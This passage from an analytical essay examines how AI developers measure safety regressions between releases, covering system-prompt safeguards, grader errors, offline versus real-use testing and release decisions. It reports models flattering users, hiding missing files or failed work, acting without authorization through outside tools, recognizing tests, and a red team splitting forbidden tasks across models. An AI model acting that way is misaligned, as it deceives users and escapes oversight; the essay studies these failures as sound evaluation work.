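| Fable 5.1 | 5.33% | 0.47% | 0% | 0.34% |

Fable 5.1 gave 46% more harmful answers than Opus 5 on the API and 68% fewer on claude.ai. The API difference is too big to be noise, at 1.67 points with a margin of error of about 0.75. Compared with Fable 5, the previous model in the same line, Fable 5.1's harmful compliance rate was about three quarters higher on the API and unchanged on claude.ai. So the claude.ai prompt reversed the increase relative to Opus 5 and eliminated the increase relative to Fable 5.

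The prompt also has a drawback, since all four models refused more benign requests on claude.ai than on the API. For Opus 5, discrimination (d) was about 4.9 without the prompt and 4.8 with it, which suggests the prompt made the model stricter but no better at telling harmful requests from benign ones.

Some of the gain on claude.ai may come from a better prompt rather than a better model. Anthropic revised the prompt before launch to address weaknesses it had found in Fable 5.1. If Opus 5 was tested with an older prompt, the claude.ai columns compare products that differ in both model and prompt. Running Opus 5 with the new prompt would show how much of the gain comes from the model. The distinction matters a lot to anyone who will use the model without that prompt, but hardly at all to people who only use claude.ai.

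Companies that build on the API get the model and Anthropic's production safeguards, but they write their own system prompts. Suppose a company runs a homework helper on Fable 5 with a short prompt about being friendly and concise, then moves to Fable 5.1 without changing the prompt. Its product is now closer to the API column than to the claude.ai column, so it may well have become less safe even though claude.ai has not. The claude.ai prompt is public, so the company could fix this if it knew about the problem, but its customers have no way of knowing. Companies considering Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on November 9, 2026, need its results without a system prompt, because a good score on claude.ai wouldn't rule out a gap as large as the last one.

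The prompt helped more on some topics than on others. In long simulated conversations on the API, Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 did worse than Mythos 5 on surveillance, biological weapons and violent extremism. On biological weapons, Fable 5.1 behaved appropriately throughout in 73% of the API conversations, compared with 94% for Fable 5. On claude.ai the figures were 89% and 92%, so the prompt closed most of the gap. The test was run without Anthropic's biology classifiers, which should stop many of the remaining failures in either setting. The prompt made no clear difference on elections, where Fable 5.1 scored 90% without it and 88% with it.

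#### Fable 5 and self-harm

The prompt helped most in conversations about suicide and self-harm, where Anthropic had reported regressions when it launched Fable 5 in June 2026. Anthropic updated the claude.ai prompt and said it was also working on the regressions in training. The Fable 5.1 card, from September, gives both models' scores, which are the share of long simulated conversations in which the model behaved appropriately throughout.

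| Model | API, no system prompt | claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 58% (± 14) | 100% |
| Sonnet 5 | 63% (± 10) | 90% (± 6) |
| Opus 5 | 69% (± 9) | 90% (± 9) |
| Fable 5.1 | 60% (± 14) | 94% (± 7) |

A rise from 58% to 100% is far too large to be chance, so the updated prompt clearly worked. But three months later, the model without the prompt scored about the same as before, so the test didn't detect any improvement from training. It could hardly have detected a small one, because it had only about 50 conversations for each Fable model, if the margins are ordinary 95% intervals. Mythos 5 has the same weights as Fable 5 and scored 54% under the same conditions, so two runs of one model can differ by four points.

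For the same reason, the fall on claude.ai from 100% to 94% is weak evidence of a regression. With 50 conversations, that would be three failures instead of none, and two equally good models would produce a split that uneven about a quarter of the time. The safeguard still needs retesting with each release, because a prompt that made up for Fable 5's weaknesses might not make up for the next model's.

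Anthropic's own experts found this to be partly true. Fable 5.1 was more likely than Mythos 5 to ask users directly whether they were having suicidal thoughts, which the experts counted as an improvement. But Fable 5.1 sometimes treated self-harm as an effective way of coping, or reinforced a user's fears about seeking help, though always in answers that discouraged self-harm and pointed to human support. Anthropic added language to the claude.ai prompt to correct this and says that it "partially mitigated" the weaknesses, which is a weaker claim than saying that the safeguard compensates for them.

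#### How good the filter has to be

An unchanged safeguard will usually let more unsafe answers through when the model behind it gets worse. When GPT-5.3 Instant did worse on sexual content, OpenAI said that ChatGPT has system-level safeguards intended to mitigate the drop. On OpenAI's difficult prompts, the share of unsafe answers had risen from 7.4% to 13.4%. Suppose a filter catches 90% of unsafe answers from either model. Unsafe answers would then reach users on 0.74% of these prompts with the old model and 1.34% with the new one. To keep the product as safe as it was, the filter would have to catch about 94.5% of the new model's unsafe answers.

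OpenAI may have improved its filter by that much, but it doesn't say so, and it gives no score with the safeguards switched on. The filter and the model may also fail on the same requests, because a request disguised well enough to get past one may get past the other. In that case, a filter with a good overall record could miss most of the new failures.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) takes the same approach to GPT-5.6 Sol, which had regressed on sexual content and gore. An additional safeguard is meant to keep graphic erotic content from reaching users. For gore, the document mentions extra protection only for users OpenAI believes are under 18, so nothing offsets the regression for adults. But OpenAI tests without system-level safeguards, as it explains in the card for GPT-5.5 Instant, "to ensure the model's underlying behavior meets our safety bar". If that bar applies to the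 underlying model, a filter can't help the model meet it.

Anthropic's cybersecurity tests of Fable 5.1 are closer to the evidence required for this argument. Anthropic gave an automated attacker up to 400 calls to the protected model. The attacker could see which requests the safeguards had blocked, then backtrack and try another approach. Fable 5.1 resisted about as well as Fable 5. Because both models had their safeguards on and faced the same attack, the result is direct evidence of whether the whole system got worse.

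Trajectory Labs, an outside tester, also spent about 74 hours looking for ways around the safeguards. It sent more than 6,500 requests and never got a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions, it did get one by splitting the task into requests that looked defensive or educational and having a weaker model supply the crucial steps. Anthropic expects that the weaker models could have done about as well without Fable 5.1. That seems plausible, and testing the weaker models alone would show whether it is true.

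#### Reporting results with and without safeguards

*Mind the Mitigation Gap*, a 2025 paper from FAR.AI, argued that companies should test models both before and after adding safety measures, because most reported only one or the other. It compared four models on their knowledge of dangerous chemistry and how often they complied with realistic dangerous requests. OpenAI's o1 and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro both complied less than 15% of the time. But o1 scored 70–75% on the knowledge test and Gemini scored 45%, so someone who got past o1's refusals would have gained much more than someone who got past Gemini's. GPT-4o knew about as much as o1 and complied with half of the requests.

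FAR.AI could not get access to models without safety training, so it estimated their dangerous knowledge with questions harmless enough not to trigger refusals. Anthropic's API column uses a different baseline, a model with safety training but no system prompt. For a new release, testing the model without safety training shows how bad a complete failure could be, testing the trained model on its own shows what developers get through the API, and testing the finished product shows what the public gets. A regression can occur in any one of these without occurring in the others.

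Publishing only the product's score hides losses from API customers. Readers have to trust that a safeguard compensates for a drop when a developer publishes only the bare model's score, as OpenAI does. Anthropic publishes both scores for harmful requests and for refusals, so outsiders can see that the change has opposite signs in the two scores. This takes little extra work, since it only requires running the same prompts twice.

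One product score may not be enough, because safeguards can work differently in each product. When Fable 5's classifiers flagged a request, the API returned a refusal, while Claude Code passed the task to Opus 4.8 and recorded the switch in a separate log. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* describes how outside testers had to choose between a "pure" score for Fable 5 alone and a "practical" score that included refusals and fallbacks. A developer who says other safeguards compensate for a drop should therefore specify which product this applies to.

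### The flagged answers are mild, or the grader is wrong

Google DeepMind's reviewers reread the answers that its automated tests had flagged in Gemini 3.6 Flash and confirmed that the losses were "overwhelmingly" either false positives or not egregious. This is a little puzzling, because none of the content-safety scores were worse than Gemini 3.5 Flash's. Violations fell in both text tests and did not change for prompts with images. Only the scores for tone and unjustified refusals got worse.

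The reviewers may have looked at individual prompts on which the new model did worse, even though the average had improved. Or the sentence may be standard wording, since Google used nearly the same words for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Either way, it doesn't justify discounting the two rows that fell, because the review looked for dangerous material in flagged answers, and a needless refusal contains none. Google DeepMind is right that the dip in tone doesn't affect safety if the new model is only a little curt when refusing a request for malware. This is less clear if the person asking is in distress, and a single score doesn't separate the two cases. Google also says it trained the model to minimize refusals for beneficial uses, so even this very small rise in refusals was in the wrong direction.

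The phrase "false positives or not egregious" also combines two different findings, and a reader can't tell which one Google made. A false positive is an acceptable answer that the grader marked as a violation, while an answer that is not egregious may still be a minor violation. If nine in ten of the flagged answers were false positives, Google should fix the grader and run the tests again, but if they were minor violations, the grader is fine and the model breaks the rules in small ways.

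#### Checking the old model's answers too

Reviewers who read only the new model's answers can reach the wrong conclusion about a regression, even if they judge every answer correctly. Suppose two models answer the same 1,000 prompts, and the grader flags 40 answers from the old model and 60 from the new one. Reviewers read only the 60 and decide that 48 are false positives, leaving 12 real violations.

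The new model's roughly 12 real violations can't be compared with the old model's 40 flagged responses, because nobody has reviewed those 40. If the grader was wrong about 80% of them too, the old model had about 8 real violations and the new model is worse. If it was wrong about only half, the old model had about 20 and the new model is safer. False positives distort the comparison only if the grader makes them at a higher rate for one model than for the other, as may have happened with the more willing Gemini 2.5 Flash. To show that the rates differ, reviewers have to read both sets, preferably without knowing which model wrote which response.

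Reading only the flagged answers also means that the count can only go down, even though automated graders miss violations too. If 1% of the new model's 940 unflagged answers were violations, that would add about 9 to the 12 that the reviewers confirmed. Reading a random sample of unflagged answers from each model would show whether this is a problem, and it would cost little compared with training a model.

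Google has better evidence for Gemini 3.6 Flash from specialists outside the development team, who try to provoke bad behavior by hand. They found its content safety similar to or better than that of Gemini 3.5 Flash, and the model met Google's launch thresholds for child safety. They also looked for problems that Google's strict policies don't cover, but they compared those results with Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the comparison can't show whether Gemini 3.6 Flash is worse than Gemini 3.5 Flash. Google gives no numbers for any of this work.

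#### A strict grader explains a low score better than a falling one

Fable 5.1 gave harmful answers on the API more often than Opus 5 did. Anthropic attributes most of the difference to its deliberately strict grading of advice on safer drug use, and smaller shares to answers about disordered eating and targeted violence.

The strict grading is a good reason to think that 5.33% overstates how often Fable 5.1 does real damage. It is a weaker reason to dismiss the increase, because Opus 5 scored 3.66% on the same test with the same grading. Anthropic says it has seen the pattern in earlier releases, so Fable 5.1 apparently does this more often. If Anthropic decided that such answers do more good than harm, it could change its policy and regrade both models, and the gap might shrink or disappear. Under the current policy, Fable 5.1 breaks the rules more often than Opus 5 did.

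The argument about harm reduction is also harder to extend to the other categories. On single questions about disordered eating, the API model's harmful compliance rate was 4.31%, compared with 2.12% for Mythos 5. The difference of 2.2 points is well outside the combined margin of error of about 1.2, yet Anthropic describes the two models as comparable here. The rate was 0.57% with the claude.ai prompt, so Anthropic might reasonably say that the prompt prevents most of the harmful compliance, but that would be an argument about safeguards, not about the grader.

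Developers sometimes say an answer is harmless because the information is easy to find. In some long conversations about child safety, Fable 5.1 accepted an academic or protective reason for a question and gave specifics about grooming. Anthropic judged that this would not meaningfully help an abuser because child-protection literature is equally detailed. Outsiders can check this claim, unlike the claim that an answer is "not egregious". But the model's answer may save someone the effort and judgment needed to find the same material.

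#### What expert reviewers can add

Anthropic's policy experts also read transcripts in each subject area. They judged the new model comparable to Mythos 5 in most areas and described what it withheld. In a test about influence operations, for example, it helped with the messages for a social media campaign but refused to write the posting schedule and account histories that would have made the accounts look like independent people. If the model still refuses the most dangerous steps, that is evidence that its extra failures are mild.

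The same experts found weaknesses that a count of bad answers would have missed. Fable 5.1 sometimes helped before establishing what the user wanted, and sometimes gave in after refusing. It was slightly more willing than Mythos 5 to speak as an extremist if the user called it an academic or historical exercise. These findings are evidence against the explanation that the grader was too strict, and including them makes the review more credible than if it had given only reasons not to worry. It would be more credible still if Anthropic had said how many transcripts the experts read and whether they knew which model had written them.

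Judging answers one at a time can miss a model giving way gradually. Each answer may be mild, but together they may give the user most of what the model refused at the start. The testers at Trajectory Labs relied on this when they split a forbidden task into permitted pieces. So a claim that the failures are minor should rest on whole conversations, with severity graded for both versions, as in Yuan and colleagues' comparison of GPT-5 and o3. Reporting only that the new model's failures were mostly mild would not show whether the old model's were milder.

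### Real use does not show it

GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.6 Sol both did worse on self-harm in offline evaluations, which use fixed or simulated conversations. In both cases, OpenAI found no increase in bad answers when it tested the models with real users.

| Test | Previous model, unsafe | New model, unsafe | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant, single answers | 7.7% | 10.5% | 36% |
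| GPT-5.3 Instant, simulated conversations | 8.0% | 8.9% | 11% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, simulated conversations | 3.3% | 9.9% | 200% |

The previous model is GPT-5.2 Instant for the first two rows and the June update of GPT-5.5 Instant for the third. OpenAI called Sol's loss statistically significant, so noise probably doesn't explain it. The online result for Sol covered mental health and emotional reliance as well as self-harm.

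Online and offline measurements can disagree even when both are correct. Online measurements show how common a problem is in use and, as OpenAI points out, pick up changes in how people behave, while the offline tests are close to a worst case. If a model gets worse only after a user has spent forty messages pushing it toward something harmful, the offline score will fall, but the average user won't notice. The loss is real but affects few people. Those people may also be the ones at greatest risk, so a low overall rate is not a reason to ignore them.

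#### What offline tests miss

OpenAI builds its offline tests around earlier models' failures, so the tests can miss new ones. If a new model handles every explicit mention of suicide well but has become worse at recognizing veiled ones, a test full of explicit mentions would show an improvement.

Real people also respond to the model they are talking to. If a new version seems warmer, some users may stay longer and tell it things they would not have told the old one. More conversations could then end badly, even if the model gives the same answers to the same messages, because more people are having that kind of conversation. OpenAI's simulated users react to the model's replies, which improves on a fixed script, but they play roles the testers designed and are unlikely to become attached to a chatbot over several weeks.

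A developer is right to measure real use and to give a good result some weight. If Sol had become three times as likely to mishandle ordinary conversations about self-harm, a large enough experiment would have shown it.

#### Why a small experiment can't rule out a rise

In its cards for GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI says only that it did not observe an increase. It gives no number of conversations, rates or confidence intervals, so readers can't tell whether these experiments were larger than the small ones it ran for GPT-5.1.

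Suppose one conversation in 10,000 contains a bad answer about self-harm, and an A/B test gives each version 50,000 conversations. The old version should produce about five bad answers. If the new version also produces five, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two rates runs from about 0.23 to 4.3, because the estimate rests on only ten events. The data are therefore consistent with a new version that fails four times as often. Sol's unsafe messages had tripled in the simulated conversations, and an A/B test of this size could show equal rates without ruling out a tripling in real use.

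If each version had 500,000 conversations and 50 bad answers, the interval would narrow to roughly 0.66 to 1.5. That would rule out a tripling but not a 36% increase like the one GPT-5.3 Instant showed on single answers.

These calculations assume that the developer can recognize every bad answer. In practice an automated grader has to read the conversations, because there are too many for people to read. Suppose the grader catches every bad answer but also wrongly flags one acceptable conversation in 1,000. In 50,000 conversations it would produce about 50 false alarms along with the five real cases. If the real cases doubled to ten, the total would go from 55 to 60, an increase too small to stand out. People could reread the flagged conversations to remove the false alarms, but they would still have only five or ten real cases to compare.

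An experiment that lasts a few days also can't show whether someone has come to depend on the chatbot after two months, though it can catch a bad answer to a sudden crisis. If a short test before launch shows no increase in emotional reliance, that is weak evidence that none will develop later.

#### The real-world test includes the safeguards

An A/B test in ChatGPT presumably runs with ChatGPT's protections in place, while OpenAI's offline tests run without them. So if the offline score falls but the online rate doesn't change, a safeguard may have caught the extra failures. That would protect ChatGPT's users, but it wouldn't make the offline result a false alarm, because companies using the same model through the API could still be getting the worse behavior.

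OpenAI could tell these explanations apart by counting how often its safeguards intervened during the experiment. If they intervened more often with the new model and the rate of bad answers stayed level, the safeguards were probably compensating. If they intervened equally often with both models, the offline prompts may just be unlike real conversations.

OpenAI plainly regards the disagreement as unresolved. In March 2026 it promised to keep monitoring GPT-5.3 Instant and to "investigate the disparities" between its offline evaluations and online testing. Five months later it made the same promise about GPT-5.6 Sol in almost the same words, without saying what it had learned from the earlier case. The investigation may have found that the offline test overstates drops, but publishing that finding would have made the August result easier to believe. Without a published explanation, two disagreements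 in the same direction on the same subject could mean that the offline test is too pessimistic, or that the online experiments are too small to detect a real drop.

#### Replaying real conversations

A developer can get some of the benefits of both methods by replaying real conversations. The developer takes a random sample of past conversations about self-harm, removes identifying details, and has both versions answer the last message. The sample comes from real use, so it isn't limited to known failures. It can also draw on months of traffic, which gives far more relevant cases than a short A/B test.

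Suppose one conversation in 100 concerns self-harm and 1% of those go wrong, for the same overall rate of one in 10,000. Replaying 20,000 self-harm conversations would produce about 200 bad answers from the old version. If the new version were 36% worse, it would produce about 273, and chance would almost never cause a difference that large. The A/B test would need about two million conversations with each version to produce as many bad answers.

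Replay is also incomplete, because the user's last message responded to an older model and the user can't react to the new one. It would miss a version that encourages people to confide more or stay longer. But it would show whether the new model gives worse answers to the things that people in trouble typically write, a narrower question that the two cards leave open.

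## From verdict to decision: releasing, blocking and withdrawing a model

A developer that finds or suspects a regression has to decide what to do about it. It can block the release and keep the old model in service. It can ship the new model and disclose the regression, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Flash, or ship it with an added safeguard, as Anthropic did when it revised the claude.ai prompt for Fable 5.1. If the problem appears only after launch, it can withdraw the model.

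Each choice has a drawback. Blocking a release also blocks whatever the new model does better, which may include parts of its safety. GPT-5.3 Instant lost six points on sexual content but gained almost nine on nonviolent illicit behavior, and a block would have kept that gain from users. Disclosure helps people who read system cards, and most users don't. A safeguard protects only the products it runs in. Withdrawal comes after some users have already had the bad answers, and it works only if the developer runs the model on its own servers, because a developer like DeepSeek can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.

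Companies disclose little about who decides whether to release, block or withdraw a model, or what rule they follow, beyond general statements such as those about Google's child-safety thresholds and Anthropic's outside testers. OpenAI gave the fullest account of a single decision after one of its launches went wrong.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Staff tested many small training changes separately, then combined them into one model and evaluated it for launch. During reinforcement learning, several reward signals scored each response on such things as whether it was correct, helpful and safe, whether users liked it, and whether it fit the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. The weight on each signal shaped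 the model's behavior.

The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they may have made the model sycophantic, or too inclined to please users. The changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and users sometimes rate agreeable answers more highly. Memory, which lets ChatGPT draw on a user's past conversations, sometimes made the problem worse, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

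Two changes that are harmless separately can be harmful together. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users rate them 0.5 and 0.9. If the main signal has 80% of the weight and user ratings have the rest, the honest answer scores higher, 0.74 to 0.66. A change that cuts the main signal's weight to 70% still leaves the honest answer ahead, 0.71 to 0.69. A second change of the same size would look equally safe if staff tested it alone. But both changes together cut the weight to 60%, so the flattering answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68, and the model learns to flatter.

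#### The checks before launch

OpenAI ran four kinds of checks on the combined model. Offline evaluations covered mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness. Experienced staff talked with the model at length, in sessions OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". Safety evaluations tested whether it met the company's safety bar, and a small A/B test showed how users reacted. For potentially frontier models, OpenAI also tests for severe risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

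Only some of OpenAI's pre-release tests could stop a launch. The blocking safety tests mostly covered direct harm by a malicious user, while OpenAI used its tests of hallucination (making up facts) and deception more to track progress than to block releases. A sycophantic chatbot, by contrast, mostly harms the person using it, who usually means no harm to anyone. OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy, although its staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for a while. It had research projects on related problems, including emotional reliance, but had not made them part of the launch process.

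The offline evaluations generally looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behavior "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style, and no one explicitly identified sycophancy during the hands-on testing.

The A/B result was weaker evidence than it looked, because OpenAI judged A/B tests partly by users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and had just trained the model on the same kind of ratings. If the model had learned to flatter users, the flattery OpenAI needed to detect would have raised its score.

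OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back the update based on the testers' impressions alone. It launched the update because users had responded well, and later called the decision "the wrong call". It doesn't name the person or committee that made it.

#### The launch and the withdrawal

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, 2025 and finished the next day. OpenAI monitored usage, internal signals and user feedback over the next two days, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, fueled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI considered this a possible safety problem because it could harm people's mental health and encourage emotional over-reliance and risky behavior.

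Late Sunday night, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the damage quickly. On Monday, April 28, it began returning everyone to the previous version of GPT-4o. The rollback took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to avoid causing new faults. It was possible because OpenAI still had a trusted, working earlier version. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle.

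Willison (2025) compares OpenAI's post *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* to a good report on a service outage, in a commentary of the same title. He thinks the biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and A/B results over the vibe checks.

He is right about this launch, but his criticism is harder to turn into a rule. OpenAI doesn't say how often its testers had felt that an update was slightly off when nothing was wrong. If they felt this about most updates, blocking every update that felt off would leave users with an aging model. But OpenAI could have delayed this update for a week, asked the testers what bothered them, and written a test for it, and users would have lost very little by waiting for the new personality.

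### What OpenAI promised and what followed

OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible grounds for blocking a launch. It committed to blocking launches based on indirect measurements or testers' impressions, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". It promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, let some volunteers try certain models early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

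The August version of GPT-5 Instant did badly on the tests for emotional reliance and mental health that came out in October 2025. OpenAI ran the tests retrospectively. They could not have blocked the release because they did not exist when the model launched, even though that was more than three months after the GPT-4o withdrawal and OpenAI had named emotional reliance as one of the dangers in May.

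The October version did far better on both, but it got slightly worse on other measures, which OpenAI published without comment. Its score on extremism fell from 0.933 to 0.925, which means little without a sample size. On SimpleQA, a set of about 4,000 factual questions, its accuracy fell from 46% to 44% and its hallucination rate rose from 49% to 52%. The standard error of the difference in hallucination rates is about 1.1 points even without pairing the results by question, so the three-point rise is probably real, unless rounding exaggerates it.

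OpenAI released the update even though hallucination was first on its list of possible blocking concerns. That was surely right, because keeping the August version would have meant keeping a model that failed most of the mental health test to avoid a few more wrong answers to trivia questions. But it means that a loss on a "blocking concern" doesn't automatically stop a launch. OpenAI weighs the loss, and it hasn't said how large one has to be to block a release.

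OpenAI has kept using the new tests. Its card for the October 2026 update of GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna includes a mental health benchmark, tests with simulated users who put pressure on the model, and a section on cases that real users had flagged. But OpenAI released GPT-6 Luna after the share of unsafe answers in its test of emotional reliance for users under 18 had more than tripled, from 7.3% for GPT-5.6 Luna to 26.6%. OpenAI began testing for emotional reliance only after the GPT-4o affair. OpenAI may be right that the additional unsafe answers were mostly mild, but a reader can't tell what score would have stopped the launch.

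OpenAI has made clearer progress on disclosure. The October 2025 card came out 24 days after the update it described. By autumn 2026, OpenAI was also publishing cards for minor updates, including the October 29 update to GPT-6 Luna. Someone comparing versions of ChatGPT now has much more information than in April 2025, when OpenAI's release notes included little about what had changed.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

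On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in ChatGPT and Codex in October. Zeff (2026), who broke the story in the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, called it a rare case of a major developer abandoning a release over safety. Researchers had raised safety concerns during internal testing. The model wrote better than its predecessors and was better at finishing difficult tasks without human help.

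Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff that the model had regressed in two areas compared with its predecessor and wasn't reliable enough to release. It was more deceptive, not always being honest with users about what it had or hadn't done. It also did worse on what OpenAI calls scope authorization, pushing ahead without asking permission and sometimes using outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) also quotes Jain as wanting development to be safe whether a model stays inside the company or reaches users.

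These two faults are worse together than apart, because a user who gets an honest report can often undo an unauthorized action. Suppose the old model exceeded its instructions in 2% of tasks and hid the fact in a tenth of those cases, so that 0.2% of tasks ended with a hidden violation. If both rates doubled, the figure would be 0.8%, four times as high. A developer that looked at each test separately would see two doublings and could underestimate the combined loss. (The 2% and the tenth are invented, since OpenAI described the regressions in words.)

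This decision appears to follow from OpenAI's May 2025 promise. Under the process OpenAI described then, its deception tests mostly tracked progress, but in 2026 a regression on deception helped stop its next flagship model. OpenAI had already tightened its process for GPT-6 Astra by introducing an alignment evaluation that could block a model even from internal use.

### GPT-6.2 Astra

Seven weeks later, on November 17, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that both scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests, they more often failed to mention what had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI found that adding instructions in Codex substantially reduced these omissions.

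The remaining fault resembles one of the two behind the decision against GPT-6.1 Astra. If a programmer asks for a data analysis and the model delivers a finished report without mentioning that one of the data files was missing, it has misled the programmer about what it did. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section called "Blocker Deception", as does the October card for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, so OpenAI was already reporting on this kind of behavior before GPT-6.2 came out.

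Some coverage made the loss sound more precise than it was. In *What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you*, Owen (2026) cites a headline from The New Stack that OpenAI's tests showed the model was twice as likely to hide coding failures, and sensibly points out that the headline gives no point of comparison. The headline also gives no starting rate. A rise from 1% to 2% would be a nuisance for most programmers, but a rise from 20% to 40% would mean they could hardly trust any report that a job was done.

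OpenAI also found that the new models were easier to jailbreak, meaning that cleverly written prompts got around their refusals more often. It responded by changing which high-risk requests the models refuse. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, credits OpenAI with reporting the regression plainly and says that the change partly made up for it. If the models now refuse more of these requests, they probably also refuse some legitimate ones, so OpenAI would have offset part of the regression by accepting more mistaken refusals.

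Mowshowitz objects more strongly to the standard itself. He thought GPT-6 Astra was already "pretty misaligned", so matching it was no great achievement. He also expects tests to become more misleading and the challenge to get harder over time, so he takes similar scores to mean that OpenAI is losing ground. There is some evidence that tests are becoming more misleading, because GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognizing when it was being tested, and a model that recognizes a test may behave better in it than in real work. More generally, showing that a model is no worse than the last one helps someone decide whether to upgrade, but it doesn't establish that either model is safe enough to release.

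### Why some regressions ship

The decisions can be set side by side.

| Model | What OpenAI knew before launch | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Some testers thought it slightly off, other results good | Released it, then withdrew it within days |
| GPT-5 Instant, October 2025 | More hallucination, much better on mental health | Released it, published scores 24 days later |
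| GPT-5.6 Sol, August 2026 | Worse on self-harm conversations, gore and sexual content | Released it with an added safeguard for sexual content |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | More deception, more unauthorized action | Shelved it |
| GPT-6 Luna, October 2026 | Seven significant losses, including emotional reliance for minors | Released it, called the extra failures mostly mild |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | More unreported obstacles, weaker against jailbreaks | Released it with added instructions and new refusal boundaries |

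There are reasons to treat GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 differently. GPT-6.1 Astra took more unauthorized actions and was less honest about them. GPT-6.2 Astra left more obstacles unmentioned but took fewer improper actions in the workplace tests, so its omissions probably concealed less. OpenAI also had a fix for the omissions that worked, at least in Codex. Programmers who use GPT-6.2 through the API write their own instructions, so they may still see the omissions.

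OpenAI's decision to release the GPT-6 Luna update on October 7, nine days after it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, is harder to explain. One possible reason is that an agent with access to somebody's files can do irreversible damage, while a chatbot's poor answer does nothing further by itself. On this view, a regression should block a release only if it affects what the model does rather than what it writes. But that rule doesn't explain why OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update, which affected only what the model wrote, and a teenager's dependence on a chatbot isn't obviously easier to reverse than a deleted file.

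Severity may explain the difference better. If GPT-6 Luna's extra failures were as mild as OpenAI says, they could do less harm than a smaller number of serious violations by an agent. OpenAI may well be weighing failures by severity consistently, but outsiders can't check. GPT-6 Luna's published scores aren't broken down by severity, and Jain's description is the only public information about GPT-6.1 Astra's results. Developers publish system cards for models they release, so the public knows least about the model that failed the bar. Publishing GPT-6.1 Astra's two failing scores would show roughly where the bar is.

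Other companies also release models with known losses. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 after rating it slightly worse than Opus 5 in its own audit. Blocking every model with a loss would stop almost all releases, since a new model tested in a dozen categories will nearly always do worse in at least one. A release rule therefore has to specify which losses matter and how much.

### Thresholds fixed in advance

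OpenAI has fixed thresholds for some dangers. Its Preparedness Framework, an internal system for classifying risk, rates models on how much they could help with things like cyberattacks. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that on August 7, 2026, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that GPT-6 Astra had reached the "critical" level. A model at that level could find and exploit unknown vulnerabilities in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI expanded its safety testing and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements.

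GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI had rated critical in cybersecurity. Reaching that threshold delayed the model's release but did not prevent it. OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful cybersecurity requests more reliably and added monitoring that could halt unauthorized activity. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that the model came out on September 3, first to a limited set of organizations, and that only a small group of trusted testers could use its strongest cybersecurity abilities.

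This is a limit on capability, which a model usually crosses by getting better, whereas a regression threshold would limit how much worse a model may get. OpenAI's approach to uncertainty in cybersecurity is still worth copying, though. It acted because it could not rule out the danger. But in its content tests for GPT-5.6 the same month, OpenAI called a score comparable if the difference was not statistically significant, so a lack of evidence counted in the model's favor. A non-inferiority margin would apply the stricter cybersecurity standard to the content tests as well.

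Written thresholds also help outsiders hold a company to account. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first model to reach the framework's "high" category for cybersecurity. Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of failing to keep its own safety commitments and so of breaking California's AI safety law. Right or wrong, the group could make that accusation only because OpenAI had written its commitments down. When OpenAI launched the GPT-4o update, it had no written rule that the launch could have broken.

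Google's child-safety thresholds apply the same idea to a model's behavior. A fixed limit suits child safety because hardly anyone would accept more sexual content involving children in return for fewer unnecessary refusals. Google reports that Gemini 3.6 Flash met its thresholds but doesn't say what they are, so a pass can hide a large decline. If the threshold were 95% safe answers, a model that fell from 99% to 96% would pass despite giving four times as many unsafe answers as before. A developer therefore needs to limit how far the score can fall between releases, as well as set a minimum.

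Another weakness of thresholds is that a developer can keep retesting until the model passes. A model that answers 94.5% of prompts safely has about a 27% chance of reaching a 95% threshold by luck on a set of 1,000, and three attempts on fresh sets raise that chance to about 60%. Requiring the whole confidence interval to be above the threshold makes this much harder. A threshold also loses its meaning when the test changes. GPT-5.3 Instant would have met a minimum score of 0.9 on self-harm conversations in March 2026 but missed it when OpenAI retested the model in August.

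### The case for judgment

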